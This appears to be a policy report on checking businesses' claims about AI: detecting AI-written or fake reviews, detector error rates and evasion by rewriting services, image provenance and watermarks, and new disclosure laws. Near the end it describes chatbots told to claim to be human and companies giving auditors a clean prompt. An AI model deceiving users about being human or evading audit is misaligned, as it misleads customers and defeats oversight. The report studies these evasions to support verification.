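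AI developers have done little to reassure outside testers. The White House commitments included rewards for people who report flaws, but companies averaged 34% on that commitment, and eight scored zero. Wang and colleagues link these scores to a 2024 finding by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that companies' protections for outside researchers were unclear and uneven, and that fear of legal action discouraged reporting. Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research.

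A developer's promise to testers wouldn't bind a shop that rents its model, so anyone testing the shop's chatbot would need the same assurance from the shop. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under federal anti-hacking law may not protect the tester either, because a chatbot's false claim to be human isn't obviously a security flaw. The shop could remove much of the risk by allowing test accounts in its terms of service and consenting in advance to recorded calls, although its employees might also have to consent to being recorded.

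## Telling genuine reviews from invented ones

Anyone checking a review has to work from its wording or from records of where it came from, because they can't question a review as they could a chatbot. The wording may help show whether AI wrote the review. People often confuse that with whether the reviewer ever used the product, which is a separate question.

| | The reviewer used the product | The reviewer never used it |
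|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | A camper complains that her tent leaked on its first night | A freelancer takes $5 to praise a tent he has never seen |
| AI wrote the text | A buyer who struggles with English has a chatbot write up his notes on the tent | A shop has a chatbot write 50 reviews by campers who don't exist |

Only the shop's 50 reviews are synthetic, but the freelancer's false review deceives customers just as much, and the Consumer Review Rule bans it too. A perfect detector of AI text would pass the freelancer's review because it contains no AI text, and would flag the struggling buyer's honest review.

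### How detectors of AI text work

A detector scores each passage, and the user picks a threshold above which a passage is labeled AI-written. Raising the threshold means fewer human-written passages are mislabeled, but more AI-written ones are missed.

Many detectors are neural networks trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart by patterns in word choice and sentence structure. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. A third, GPTZero, relies on how predictable the text is. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the words before it. AI text tends to use likely words, so a predictable passage looks machine-made. GPTZero also measures how much predictability varies across the text.

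Short texts are hard to judge because they contain little evidence. If each word's surprise varied independently, the average over a 30-word review would be about four times as noisy as the average over a 500-word article, since the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the length.

### Accuracy on texts as short as reviews

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on human texts from before 2020 and on AI versions matched for length and content. Four AI models wrote the versions, so the table shows how many AI reviews each detector missed as a range across the models.

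| Detector | Real Amazon reviews wrongly flagged | AI-written Amazon reviews missed | Real Amazon reviews under 50 words wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 1.9% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | No result; it refused some short texts |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 3.0% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 31% | 26–51% | 29% |

The commercial detectors far outperformed the shoppers in earlier experiments, who did little better than guessing. But Jabarian and Imas set each threshold to get the best result on these same texts, and someone who has to choose a threshold in advance may do worse. Their 200 Amazon reviews averaged 80 words, while *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) found an average of only 33 words across 13.8 million reviews on Trustpilot. Jabarian and Imas did test texts under 50 words, but they used just 160 human passages, some of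 them from blogs and news.

Other researchers are more pessimistic about short texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) judged current detectors unreliable on very short passages and left individual reviews out of their study. They used a free version of Pangram, which needs at least 50 words. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, caught 72% of AI texts at full length but 32% at 50 words. The detector RADAR appeared to do better on short texts only because it also flagged 61% of the human-written ones.

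General chatbots can't replace a detector. Meng and colleagues gave their 50 product reviews to seven chatbots, which did no better than the human participants.

A seller can also try to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI texts through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites text to seem human-written, GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI gave newer models five passages by one author and asked them to imitate the style. The three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, but 1% or less of the texts the models wrote from a plain request. Those passages were about 500 words long, but a seller could just as easily give a model five real reviews of a tent and ask for a sixth.

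### What a flag means

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the reviews it flags. Suppose AI wrote 5% of the reviews on a site, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 reviews, AI wrote 500, and the detector flags 475 of them. It also flags 190 of the 9,500 that people wrote. So 475 of the 665 flagged reviews, or about 71%, are AI-written. If AI wrote only 1% of the reviews, just 32% of those the detector flagged would be AI-written.

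These figures concern only who wrote the text. If, for illustration, 40% of the AI-written reviews came from real buyers who wanted help with their writing, only 285 of the 665 flagged reviews, or 43%, would be synthetic reviews. A journalist who published the whole list as fake would falsely accuse hundreds of people.

A detector might flag fewer genuine buyers if they wrote their own drafts and used AI only to polish them. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of reviews that academics write of each other's papers, tested a detector called MELD. It flagged almost every review that AI had written outright, but only 39.5% of 2,100 human reviews that AI had polished without dropping any of their points. A detector could therefore flag one honest customer's review and not another's because the second customer wrote a draft first.

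### Workado's 98%

A detector can do well on one type of text and badly on another. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained one on machine-written Google reviews. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, it scored 99.98% on similar reviews but did worse on Reddit posts, news and film reviews.

The American company Workado advertised that its detector for AI-generated text was over 98% accurate, and extended the claim to all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT (Federal Register, 2025). The company said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text.

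If that detector was right 53% of the time about both AI and human text, only about 6% of the reviews it flagged on the example site would be AI-written. Picking reviews at random would do almost as well, since AI wrote 5% of the site's reviews.

Workado settled, and the FTC later made the order final. The order bars the company from making claims about accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four yearly reports. The FTC did not mention a payment in its announcement.

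Before accusing a shop of inventing reviews based on a detector's results, an outsider should test the detector on reviews whose origin is known. Reviews posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a good source of human text, and a chatbot can write AI versions of the same length.

### How common AI-written reviews are

A researcher can estimate how much of a site's text is AI-written without knowing which flags are right. In the example above, the detector flags 6.65% of all reviews. Subtracting the 2% false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the 95% detection rate and the false-alarm rate gives (6.65 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 5%, which is the true share. The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found that the free version of Pangram flagged about 1% of .com pages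 collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a 1% result for later pages would be little evidence of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues used older pages to correct for such false alarms in their estimate that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026. Their figure does not cover individual reviews.

Most estimates of how many reviews are AI-generated come from companies that sell detectors. Pangram's Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran the company's detector on 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products and counted 909 as AI-generated "with high confidence". Spero does not mention correcting for errors. At the 0.5% false-alarm rate that Jabarian and Imas measured, people would have written about 150 of the 909, though a stricter threshold would reduce that number. Spero accepts that well-meaning customers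 may have used AI to write some of the others.

Spero also found that 93% of the AI-written reviews had Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, which shows that the reviewer bought the product, and concluded that the badge is no longer a reliable sign of trust. But the article does not give the share of human-written reviews with the badge, which is needed to support that conclusion. If that share were 95%, for example, AI-written reviews would be slightly less likely to have the badge. Gillham, the founder of the rival seller Originality.ai, reported in *AI Content in Amazon Reviews* that verified reviews were 1.4 times less likely to contain AI text, so the two results may be compatible. His company ran its own detector on about 2,000 reviews and found that AI use had risen by roughly 400% since ChatGPT's launch, from a very low level.

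The Transparency Company, which uses software to detect fake reviews, studied 73 million reviews. The company judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake and 2.3 million, or about 3%, to be partly or wholly AI-written, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Even if all 2.3 million were fake, a search for AI text alone would have missed more than three quarters of the likely fakes.

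Review platforms publish their own counts of suspected AI-generated reviews. Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 in 2025, and Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025). Both companies benefit from looking vigilant, even without selling a detector. Tripadvisor also linked 360,000 removed reviews to schemes in which businesses rewarded their staff for positive reviews, so by its own count these schemes accounted for more removals than AI did.

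### Purchases, timing and shared reviewers

A purchase record is direct evidence of whether the reviewer could have used the product, but it is weaker evidence if the seller secretly paid for the purchase. Someone can also have a genuine experience without buying anything, such as a wheelchair user who couldn't get into a restaurant. *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper from the British consumer group Which?, says that people who sell fake reviews use old accounts with a genuine history, which can get a fake review past a check on the account but not past a check on the particular purchase.

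Outsiders can often see when reviews appeared. The Ohio Attorney General's *Beware of AI-generated customer reviews* (2025) advises shoppers to look for a sudden flood of five-star reviews, repeated phrases, and reviewers who have posted only one or two reviews. A flood can have an innocent cause, such as a sale or a shop's email asking all its December customers for feedback. Still, Which? built a working model for finding suspicious app reviews from little more than bulk posting, unusual review lengths and the share of five-star ratings. It also cites UK government research in which clusters of review activity were the best predictor of fakes.

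Lerman and colleagues used timing to look for AI use in reviews without a text detector. They picked ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a cheaper or more efficient model, and compared Trustpilot reviews from the seven days before each date with those from the seven days after. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed experience with the business, served as the control group. If a price cut or new model helped people fake reviews, unverified reviews should change more than verified ones.

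The average rating of unverified reviews fell slightly, by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share with one star rose by about a third of a percentage point. New models, not price cuts, accounted for the effect. Bursts of reviews also followed the releases. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack their rivals, but they note that Trustpilot may just be better at removing fake praise. Unhappy customers, who already favour unverified reviews, may instead have found it easier to write complaints with a better chatbot. The method can't identify any particular fake review or show how common AI-written reviews are.

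Shared reviewers can be stronger evidence that reviews are invented. If two products each had 200 reviewers drawn independently at random from a million shoppers, they would share 0.04 reviewers on average (200 × 200 / 1,000,000). If they actually share 30, chance is a very poor explanation, but an investigator would still have to rule out ordinary ones, such as shoppers buying a camera and a case that fits it.

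### Watching sellers buy reviews

All these methods are hard to test, because a researcher needs some reviews or products that are definitely fraudulent. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) found them through large private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, typically promising to refund anyone who bought the product and left five stars. The researchers recorded by hand which products the sellers were promoting, then tracked those products' reviews, ratings, sales ranks, prices and advertising on Amazon.

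Some sellers bought reviews for products that already had many reviews and high ratings. He and colleagues explain in a later overview that buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in both ratings and the number of reviews. They used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that buying reviews caused a large increase in sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were of poor quality.

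Real people with real orders wrote these reviews, so neither an AI detector nor a purchase check would have caught them. The evidence was the seller's offer of a refund. Researchers can use such offers to identify products whose sellers were looking for fake reviews, but not to find every fake review of those products. This method also misses sellers who recruit where researchers can't see them.

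Later research built on these observations. In a study of 1,500 such products, sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. *Misinformation and Mistrust* combined observed purchases of fake reviews with a survey that paid shoppers to estimate carefully how common fakes were. This let it examine the harm from shoppers believing false reviews as well as the harm from shoppers distrusting honest ones.

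The Facebook posts also gave researchers a way to test the analysis of shared reviewers. One researcher told Nautilus that sellers have to buy their reviews from a relatively small number of people, so their products form unusual clusters that researchers can spot with high accuracy. AI should weaken this evidence less than it weakens evidence from the text, because a chatbot can write a thousand different reviews for almost nothing, but the seller still needs accounts to post them and, for a purchase badge, orders.

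### What a shop or platform could open to outsiders

Amazon reported blocking more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, more than 250 million in 2023 (Amazon, 2024), and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives only "hundreds of millions", so a reader can't tell whether the number went up or down.

Outsiders can't check these counts, and even exact counts would reveal little about what shoppers see. If all 275 million blocked reviews were fake, a 90% detection rate would mean about 31 million fakes got through, while a 50% rate would mean 275 million did. A higher count could mean better detection, more fraud or more honest reviews blocked by mistake. Trustpilot's figures are a little more useful because they are shares, though Trustpilot still decides what counts as a fake. According to TechInformed, fakes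 made up 7.4% of the reviews submitted in 2024, up from 6.1% in 2023.

Amazon has better evidence than any outsider, including sign-in activity and links between accounts. Platforms argue that revealing how they use such signals would help people who sell fake reviews. Which? replies that the platforms have offered no evidence for this, and that the more open ones have seen no ill effects. Its investigators got fake reviews onto a wide range of major platforms. One review read, in French, "This is a fake company and fake reviews."

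A platform could keep its detection methods secret and still allow three kinds of check:

- **Sampled proof of purchase.** An auditor picks 300 published reviews at random, and the shop produces an order, a payment and a delivery record for each. If all 300 have them, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the shop's reviews lack a purchase. The auditor should confirm some payments with the bank or card company, since a shop can invent its own orders, and ask some buyers whether anyone refunded them privately.
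- **Removal logs.** These would record each rejected or deleted review with its date, star rating, reason and who complained. They could reveal a system like Fashion Nova's, which allegedly posted four- and five-star reviews automatically and held back lower ones. Which? reports that in 2021, 86% of the reviews that businesses flagged on Trustpilot had one star. Trustpilot upheld 77.2% of businesses' reports but only 16% of consumers'. When a business complained, the reviewer might have to prove the experience, and silence meant removal.
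- **Access for researchers.** Researchers could take a random sample of published reviews, examine the account data behind them and estimate how many fakes remain. Which? points out that Meta already samples Facebook content in this way to estimate how much of it breaks the rules, though Meta does the sampling itself.

A shop that promises not to publish synthetic reviews on its own website could easily offer the first check, because it already has the order records. Which? thinks online retailers in this position should require proof of purchase for every review.

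### The privacy of reviewers

Requiring all reviewers to prove who they are would stop some invented customers, but it would also keep some real ones from posting, probably including people with the most to fear from the business. An order history can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a home address, and a business may try to punish someone who criticised it. Trustpilot lets reviewers use pseudonyms, and its identity check, which uses a photo ID and a selfie, is optional.

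An auditor could check proof of purchase without publicly identifying customers by inspecting the records on the shop's premises, replacing names with random numbers and publishing only how many reviews had a matching order. Contacting buyers about private refunds is more intrusive, so the shop could ask customers for permission when they submit a review. If many refused, the auditor would have to report that, because buyers who had taken a private refund would be the least likely to agree.

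Removal logs could reveal who wrote a review even if they leave out names. A dentist who saw the date and star rating of a rejected review might work out which patient wrote it. For small businesses, a platform could publish yearly totals and let only the auditor see the individual entries.

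## Proving where an image came from

Unlike a posted review, a picture file can contain evidence of its own origin. Signed provenance data is a record of how someone made and edited a picture, attached to the file and protected by a digital signature. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that an image generator adds to the pixels, which a detector can later use to show that the picture came from that generator. A brand that promises not to use AI-generated people needs to show that its pictures came from a camera, and only signed provenance data can help with that.

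### How a signed record works

The best-known standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It calls the records Content Credentials. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a camera can attach a record as it takes a picture, an AI tool can attach one to its output, and someone can also add one to an existing file. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, sets out the parts of a record. In outline, the process works like this:

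1. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, about such things as the device, the date and the settings.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single pixel. The hash ties the assertions to this picture.
3. It gathers the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
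4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a "manifest" and stores this in the file.
5. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a manifest of its own that lists the edits and refers back to the camera's.
6. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks each signature and looks up who holds the keys.

The last step depends on certificates, in which a trusted authority vouches that a key belongs to, say, Nikon. Web browsers use the same technology to confirm that a bank's website is genuine (C2PA, 2025).

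A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the holder of a particular key signed it, but not that the record is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) emphasises this distinction. A brand could attach a record that describes an AI-made woman as a photograph, sign it with its own key, and pass every check. So an outsider needs to know whether the earliest signature came from a camera or from the brand's own software.

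### How an invisible watermark works

An old, simple scheme shows the principle. The generator keeps a secret pattern that randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. It brightens each +1 pixel and darkens each −1 pixel by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for anyone to see. The detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its +1 or −1 and adds up the results.

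In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out. If the picture has a million pixels and their brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the total will usually be within about 50,000 of zero (50 × √1,000,000). The watermark adds one for every pixel, so it raises the total by a million, or 20 times the usual variation. But if someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the watermark adds only 10,000, which is twice the usual variation of 5,000. About one unmarked crop in 44 would have a total that high by chance.

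Google's SynthID replaces the fixed pattern with neural networks. One network learns to make changes that people don't notice, and another learns to recognise them even after someone has compressed or recoloured the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Only trusted testers could use the checking service it described, but in November 2025 Google began letting anyone upload a picture to its Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI had made it.

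### What each result means

| Result | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The signature is valid, so the record is unchanged since signing. The record may still be false or incomplete. | The detector found the mark, so the generator probably made or edited at least part of the picture. |
| Negative | The signature doesn't match the file. Someone may have tampered with it, or may just have saved it in a program that doesn't support the standard. | The detector found no mark. The picture may be a photograph, another company's AI may have made it, or editing may have destroyed the mark. |
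| Missing | The file has no record, so its origin is unknown. | Nobody could run the right detector, so the result is unknown. |

A positive watermark result doesn't prove that a brand used an AI-generated person. If a retoucher used Google's tools to remove a seagull from a beach photograph, the picture might carry the watermark even though the woman in it is real. A rival could also run the brand's photograph through an AI editor and circulate the marked copy as evidence of cheating. A tester should therefore download the picture from the brand's own website and record where it came from.

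### Why a missing watermark is weak evidence

Suppose a brand publishes 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show AI-generated people, and 38% of those 100 carry a mark that a detector can find. The detector finds 38 and leaves 62 among the 900 real photographs. A picture with no mark has about a 6% chance of showing an AI-generated person, down from 10% before the check. If the brand deliberately chose a generator that doesn't mark its output, the check would find nothing and the chance would stay at 10%.

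Suppose instead that the brand publishes unbroken camera records for 720 of its 900 real photographs and obtains false ones for two of its 100 AI-made pictures. Only two of the 722 pictures with records, or about 0.3%, show an AI-generated person, compared with 98 of the 278 without records, or about 35%. A missing record would be a reason for suspicion at a brand that normally publishes them, but it means very little at most brands, because even their genuine photographs reach customers without one.

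### One photograph, from shoot to website

A hypothetical example shows where a record can fail. A swimwear brand photographs a model called Ana on a beach and wants customers to be able to confirm she is real.

The photographer needs a camera that signs its pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer model to do so. The brand could still cheat by photographing an AI-generated woman displayed on a large, sharp screen. The camera would sign the result, and every statement in the record would be true, because the camera did take that picture on that date. Some Sony cameras record depth information, which can reveal that the subject was flat. Other frames from the shoot would also help, since a real session produces hundreds of pictures of Ana from different angles.

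A camera can also sign a picture it didn't take. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, which should have warned anyone who checked the picture. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid and another company's tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

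Ana's picture then goes to a retoucher. If the retoucher's software supports the standard and has the feature switched on, it adds the edits to the record. If it doesn't support the standard, the connection to the camera breaks. Another program can sign the file afterwards, but *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that this signature covers only the pixels the program received and can't show whether they came from a camera. The paper calls this "garbage in, gospel out". A check of the final picture might therefore show a valid signature and a respectable software company's name, but nothing about the shoot.

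Next, an advertising agency uses AI to extend the sky to make room for a slogan. An accurate record will now list AI use, although Ana is still real and the brand has kept its promise. Viewing software that showed only an "AI" badge would mislead customers. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that provenance works best when people can inspect and challenge the claims behind it. In this case, customers would need to compare the camera's version with the final one and see that the AI changed only the sky.

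The record is most likely to disappear when the picture goes online. Websites shrink pictures so that pages load faster, and the software they use often deletes the attached data. Guidance from C2PA also describes a publisher that wants to remove all details of the capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. The publisher may have good reasons, such as hiding where Ana was staying, but it would delete the evidence a customer most needs. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots and most uploads also strip the record, so a customer who saves Ana's picture from social media will usually get a file without it.

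The brand can avoid much of this by keeping the signed original and publishing a link to it beside the advertisement. It could also put a watermark in the web version that identifies the image as a real photograph, rather than an AI-made one, and leads back to the full record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* recommends this combination because a watermark holds little information but can survive changes that destroy a manifest.

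Even the original may later fail a check. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a signed picture from the Arizona Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They also replaced the signing date on one picture, and the location on a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and the checking tools detected neither change. C2PA certifies products that follow its standard, but they found that the certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

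Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Some of these faults matter more than others for Ana's picture. A false location wouldn't mean she is synthetic, but a false date matters if the promise took effect on a particular day, and a camera that signs AI images defeats the purpose of the record. A signed original isn't proof by itself, but it is still useful evidence, especially alongside the other frames, the contract and Ana's own confirmation.

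### How many generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). They made at least two pictures with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt that openly asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for hidden marks and read each company's documentation and any public code.

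Only 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%, used a machine-readable mark. Twelve of these attached ordinary or signed data to the file, where it is easy to remove. Eight put an invisible watermark in the pixels, and one of them, Google's Gemini, used both methods. Nine systems added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. The other four, or 8% of the 50, had a visible label on every picture.

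Eight out of ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, but the marking often disappeared when others used those models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, only two of the ten systems tested produced marked images, although many of the models' developers marked images made with their own tools. A developer's statement that it watermarks its images therefore doesn't cover every app that uses its model.

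These figures date from before any of the marking laws took effect, and companies have updated their products since. Rijsbosch and colleagues could also have missed watermarks that companies kept secret. The 38% is a share of systems, not pictures, so if most people use the big companies' tools, the share of AI pictures with marks could be much higher. But a brand that wants to deceive its customers can deliberately choose a generator that doesn't mark its images, and 31 of the systems in this test appeared to be unmarked.

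### Whether platforms show the labels

A mark helps customers only if somebody shows it to them. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. All eight could have read the credentials, but only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The test used only one video, so the platforms may handle others differently.

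Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same year. It published 516 AI-generated pictures and videos on several major platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. A missing label on a brand's Instagram advertisement therefore does not show that the model pictured is a real person.

Neither test measured whether platforms make the opposite mistake of putting AI labels on real photographs. That could be just as damaging for a brand with a pledge. Ana's photograph, with its extended sky, might get the same label as an image of a wholly synthetic woman, and the brand would then need the camera's record to defend itself.

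### Wizards of the Coast

In January 2024, a few weeks after announcing that artists and writers must not use generative AI to create final *Magic: The Gathering* products, the card game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, faced questions about its own advertising. On 4 January it posted an advertisement that showed new cards in an old-fashioned laboratory. Fans quickly pointed out details that looked AI-made, such as a gauge with meaningless markings. The company replied that humans, not AI, had made the art, but this turned out to be wrong.

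The fans kept looking, and Dave Rapoza, an artist who had worked on the game, said he would stop working for the company. On 7 January Wizards admitted its mistake. It said that the picture came from an outside supplier and that, although a person had put it together, AI components now found in standard tools such as Photoshop had "crept into our marketing creative".

The fans couldn't prove that AI had made the gauge, but their suspicions led the company to look again, and the decisive evidence came from the company's side.

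The denial seems to have been an honest mistake, since a company that was knowingly lying would have had little reason to reverse itself within three days. Wizards had spoken confidently about work it hadn't done itself, and it could have been right about its own staff but wrong about the picture. It later told customers it was reviewing how it worked with suppliers on marketing images. Its earlier rule had covered products, so the advertisement may not have broken it.

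This shows why a brand should ask its suppliers for the working files before it answers its critics. For a composite picture, these should include the separate layers, the source of each one and any record of AI tools. A supplier's signed "no AI" form is much weaker evidence, because a designer may not think of a Photoshop button as AI. The contract should list which tools need permission. Otherwise, a designer who used AI to fill a gap in a background and one who used it to generate a whole woman could both honestly say they "only used Photoshop".

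### Laws on labels and marks

New York, California and the EU now have laws on AI-made pictures. Some require the advertiser to tell customers, and others require the company behind the generator to mark its output.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York synthetic performer law | Businesses that produce or create advertisements | Disclose a synthetic performer conspicuously | 9 June 2026 |
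| California SB 1050 | Advertisers | Disclose a synthetic performer who features prominently | Signed 16 September 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Companies that make publicly available generators | Put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and sound, and offer a free tool to check for it | 2 August 2026; wider since 30 September |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generators | Mark output in a form that machines can read | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on the market |
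| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |

New York's law comes closest to a pledge about people. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digitally created asset intended to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognisable as any real one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) says the duty to disclose depends on the presence of such a performer in the advertisement. The duty applies whether or not anyone was misled, so the law, like AB 1609's flat ban, avoids the "reasonable person" dispute.

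The law applies only if the business has "actual knowledge" that the performer is synthetic. An outsider who proved that AI had made the woman in an advertisement would still need evidence that the brand knew, and that evidence is usually in emails and invoices. A brand could even benefit from not asking its supplier whether the performer is synthetic. Wizards might have used ignorance as a defence when it first denied using AI, if its picture had shown a person instead of a gauge.

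The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a court counted 100 unlabelled advertisements separately, the total would be $1,000 + 99 × $5,000, or $496,000. A brand might well earn more from leaving the label off a single large campaign than it would pay in penalties. The law also exempts audio advertisements and some promotions for films, games and similar works. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives customers no express right to sue, so enforcement would probably fall to the state's attorney general.

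Advertising groups fought the bill. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the American Association of Advertising Agencies warned of uncertainty about compliance, and that the state's broadcasters worried the definition was too broad. The broadcasters have a point, because the definition includes assets "modified" with a software algorithm. A heavily retouched photograph of an unknown model could raise the question of whether she is still a human performer.

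California's SB 1050 is similar. *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (Governor of California, 2026) announced its signing in September. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that the law also covers audio-only advertisements, which matters for radio because a station with real hosts could still broadcast an advertisement read by an AI voice. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027 unless its text sets another date.

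Both laws allow synthetic performers in advertisements as long as the advertiser discloses them, but Aerie has promised never to use any. If Aerie used one, a label would prove that it had broken its pledge, and leaving the label off would break the law as well. An advertisement with no label is still weak evidence that the model is real, because the advertiser decides whether to add one.

### Marks from the generator

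The California AI Transparency Act requires a company that makes a generator to include a hidden disclosure when the system generates an image. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The company must also offer a free tool that checks for it. The original law covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and required them to offer an optional visible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed both provisions on 30 September, so systems with fewer users now need the hidden disclosure too, and no system has to offer a visible label.

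SB 1000 also excludes "minor" changes such as cropping, resizing and adjusting colours. A company could make the same exception in its pledge, so that using AI to straighten a photograph would not count as a breach. It would still have to decide whether skin smoothing is minor, which could matter a great deal to Dove's customers.

An amendment, AB 853, extended the law beyond generators. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in the content they share, and from 2028, recording devices sold in California must offer an option to embed it (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). The platform rule addresses the failure the *Washington Post* found. The device rule could eventually help honest brands more, because photo shoots would routinely produce signed originals.

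State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). A company whose generator left out the required marks for 30 days could therefore owe $150,000 for that omission. The law gives investigators a better chance of finding a mark in a generated picture, but it doesn't require a brand that only publishes the picture to disclose anything.

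Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on providers. Their marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Data that is lost when someone takes a screenshot may not meet that standard on its own. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission published a voluntary code in June that sets out practical steps for complying.

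Under Article 50(4), a brand that publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The Act's definition covers AI-made pictures that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. An invented woman resembles nobody in particular, so a brand could argue that she isn't a deepfake. A regulator could reply that "existing persons" includes people in general, or that the picture falsely shows someone wearing a real swimsuit on a real beach. New York's law avoids this argument because it specifically covers performers who can't be identified. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says companies don't have to label content they published before the EU duties began, so an old campaign may legally remain online without a label.

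No regulator appears to have announced a case under any of these laws by early December 2026. New York's law is six months old, and the EU's deadline for older generators passed this week. Until a court rules, nobody knows how much a brand must find out from its suppliers before New York treats it as knowing that a performer is synthetic.

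## Auditors and human-made labels

A brand holds the emails and invoices that would show whether it knew its model was synthetic. Customers can't demand to see them, but the brand can show them to an auditor and then tell customers that someone independent has looked. How much weight customers should give that depends on what the auditor saw and who paid for the audit.

### What an auditor would ask for

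There is no established procedure for auditing a company's promise not to deceive customers. The court cases and chatbot tests suggest which records would be worth requesting and how a dishonest company might evade each request.

| Record | What the auditor would do with it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, with every past version and its dates | Look for instructions to claim to be human or to dodge the question, then test each version | Hand over a clean prompt and use another |
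| Conversation logs | Find customers who asked whether they were talking to a person, and grade the replies | Delete the worst conversations, or never save them |
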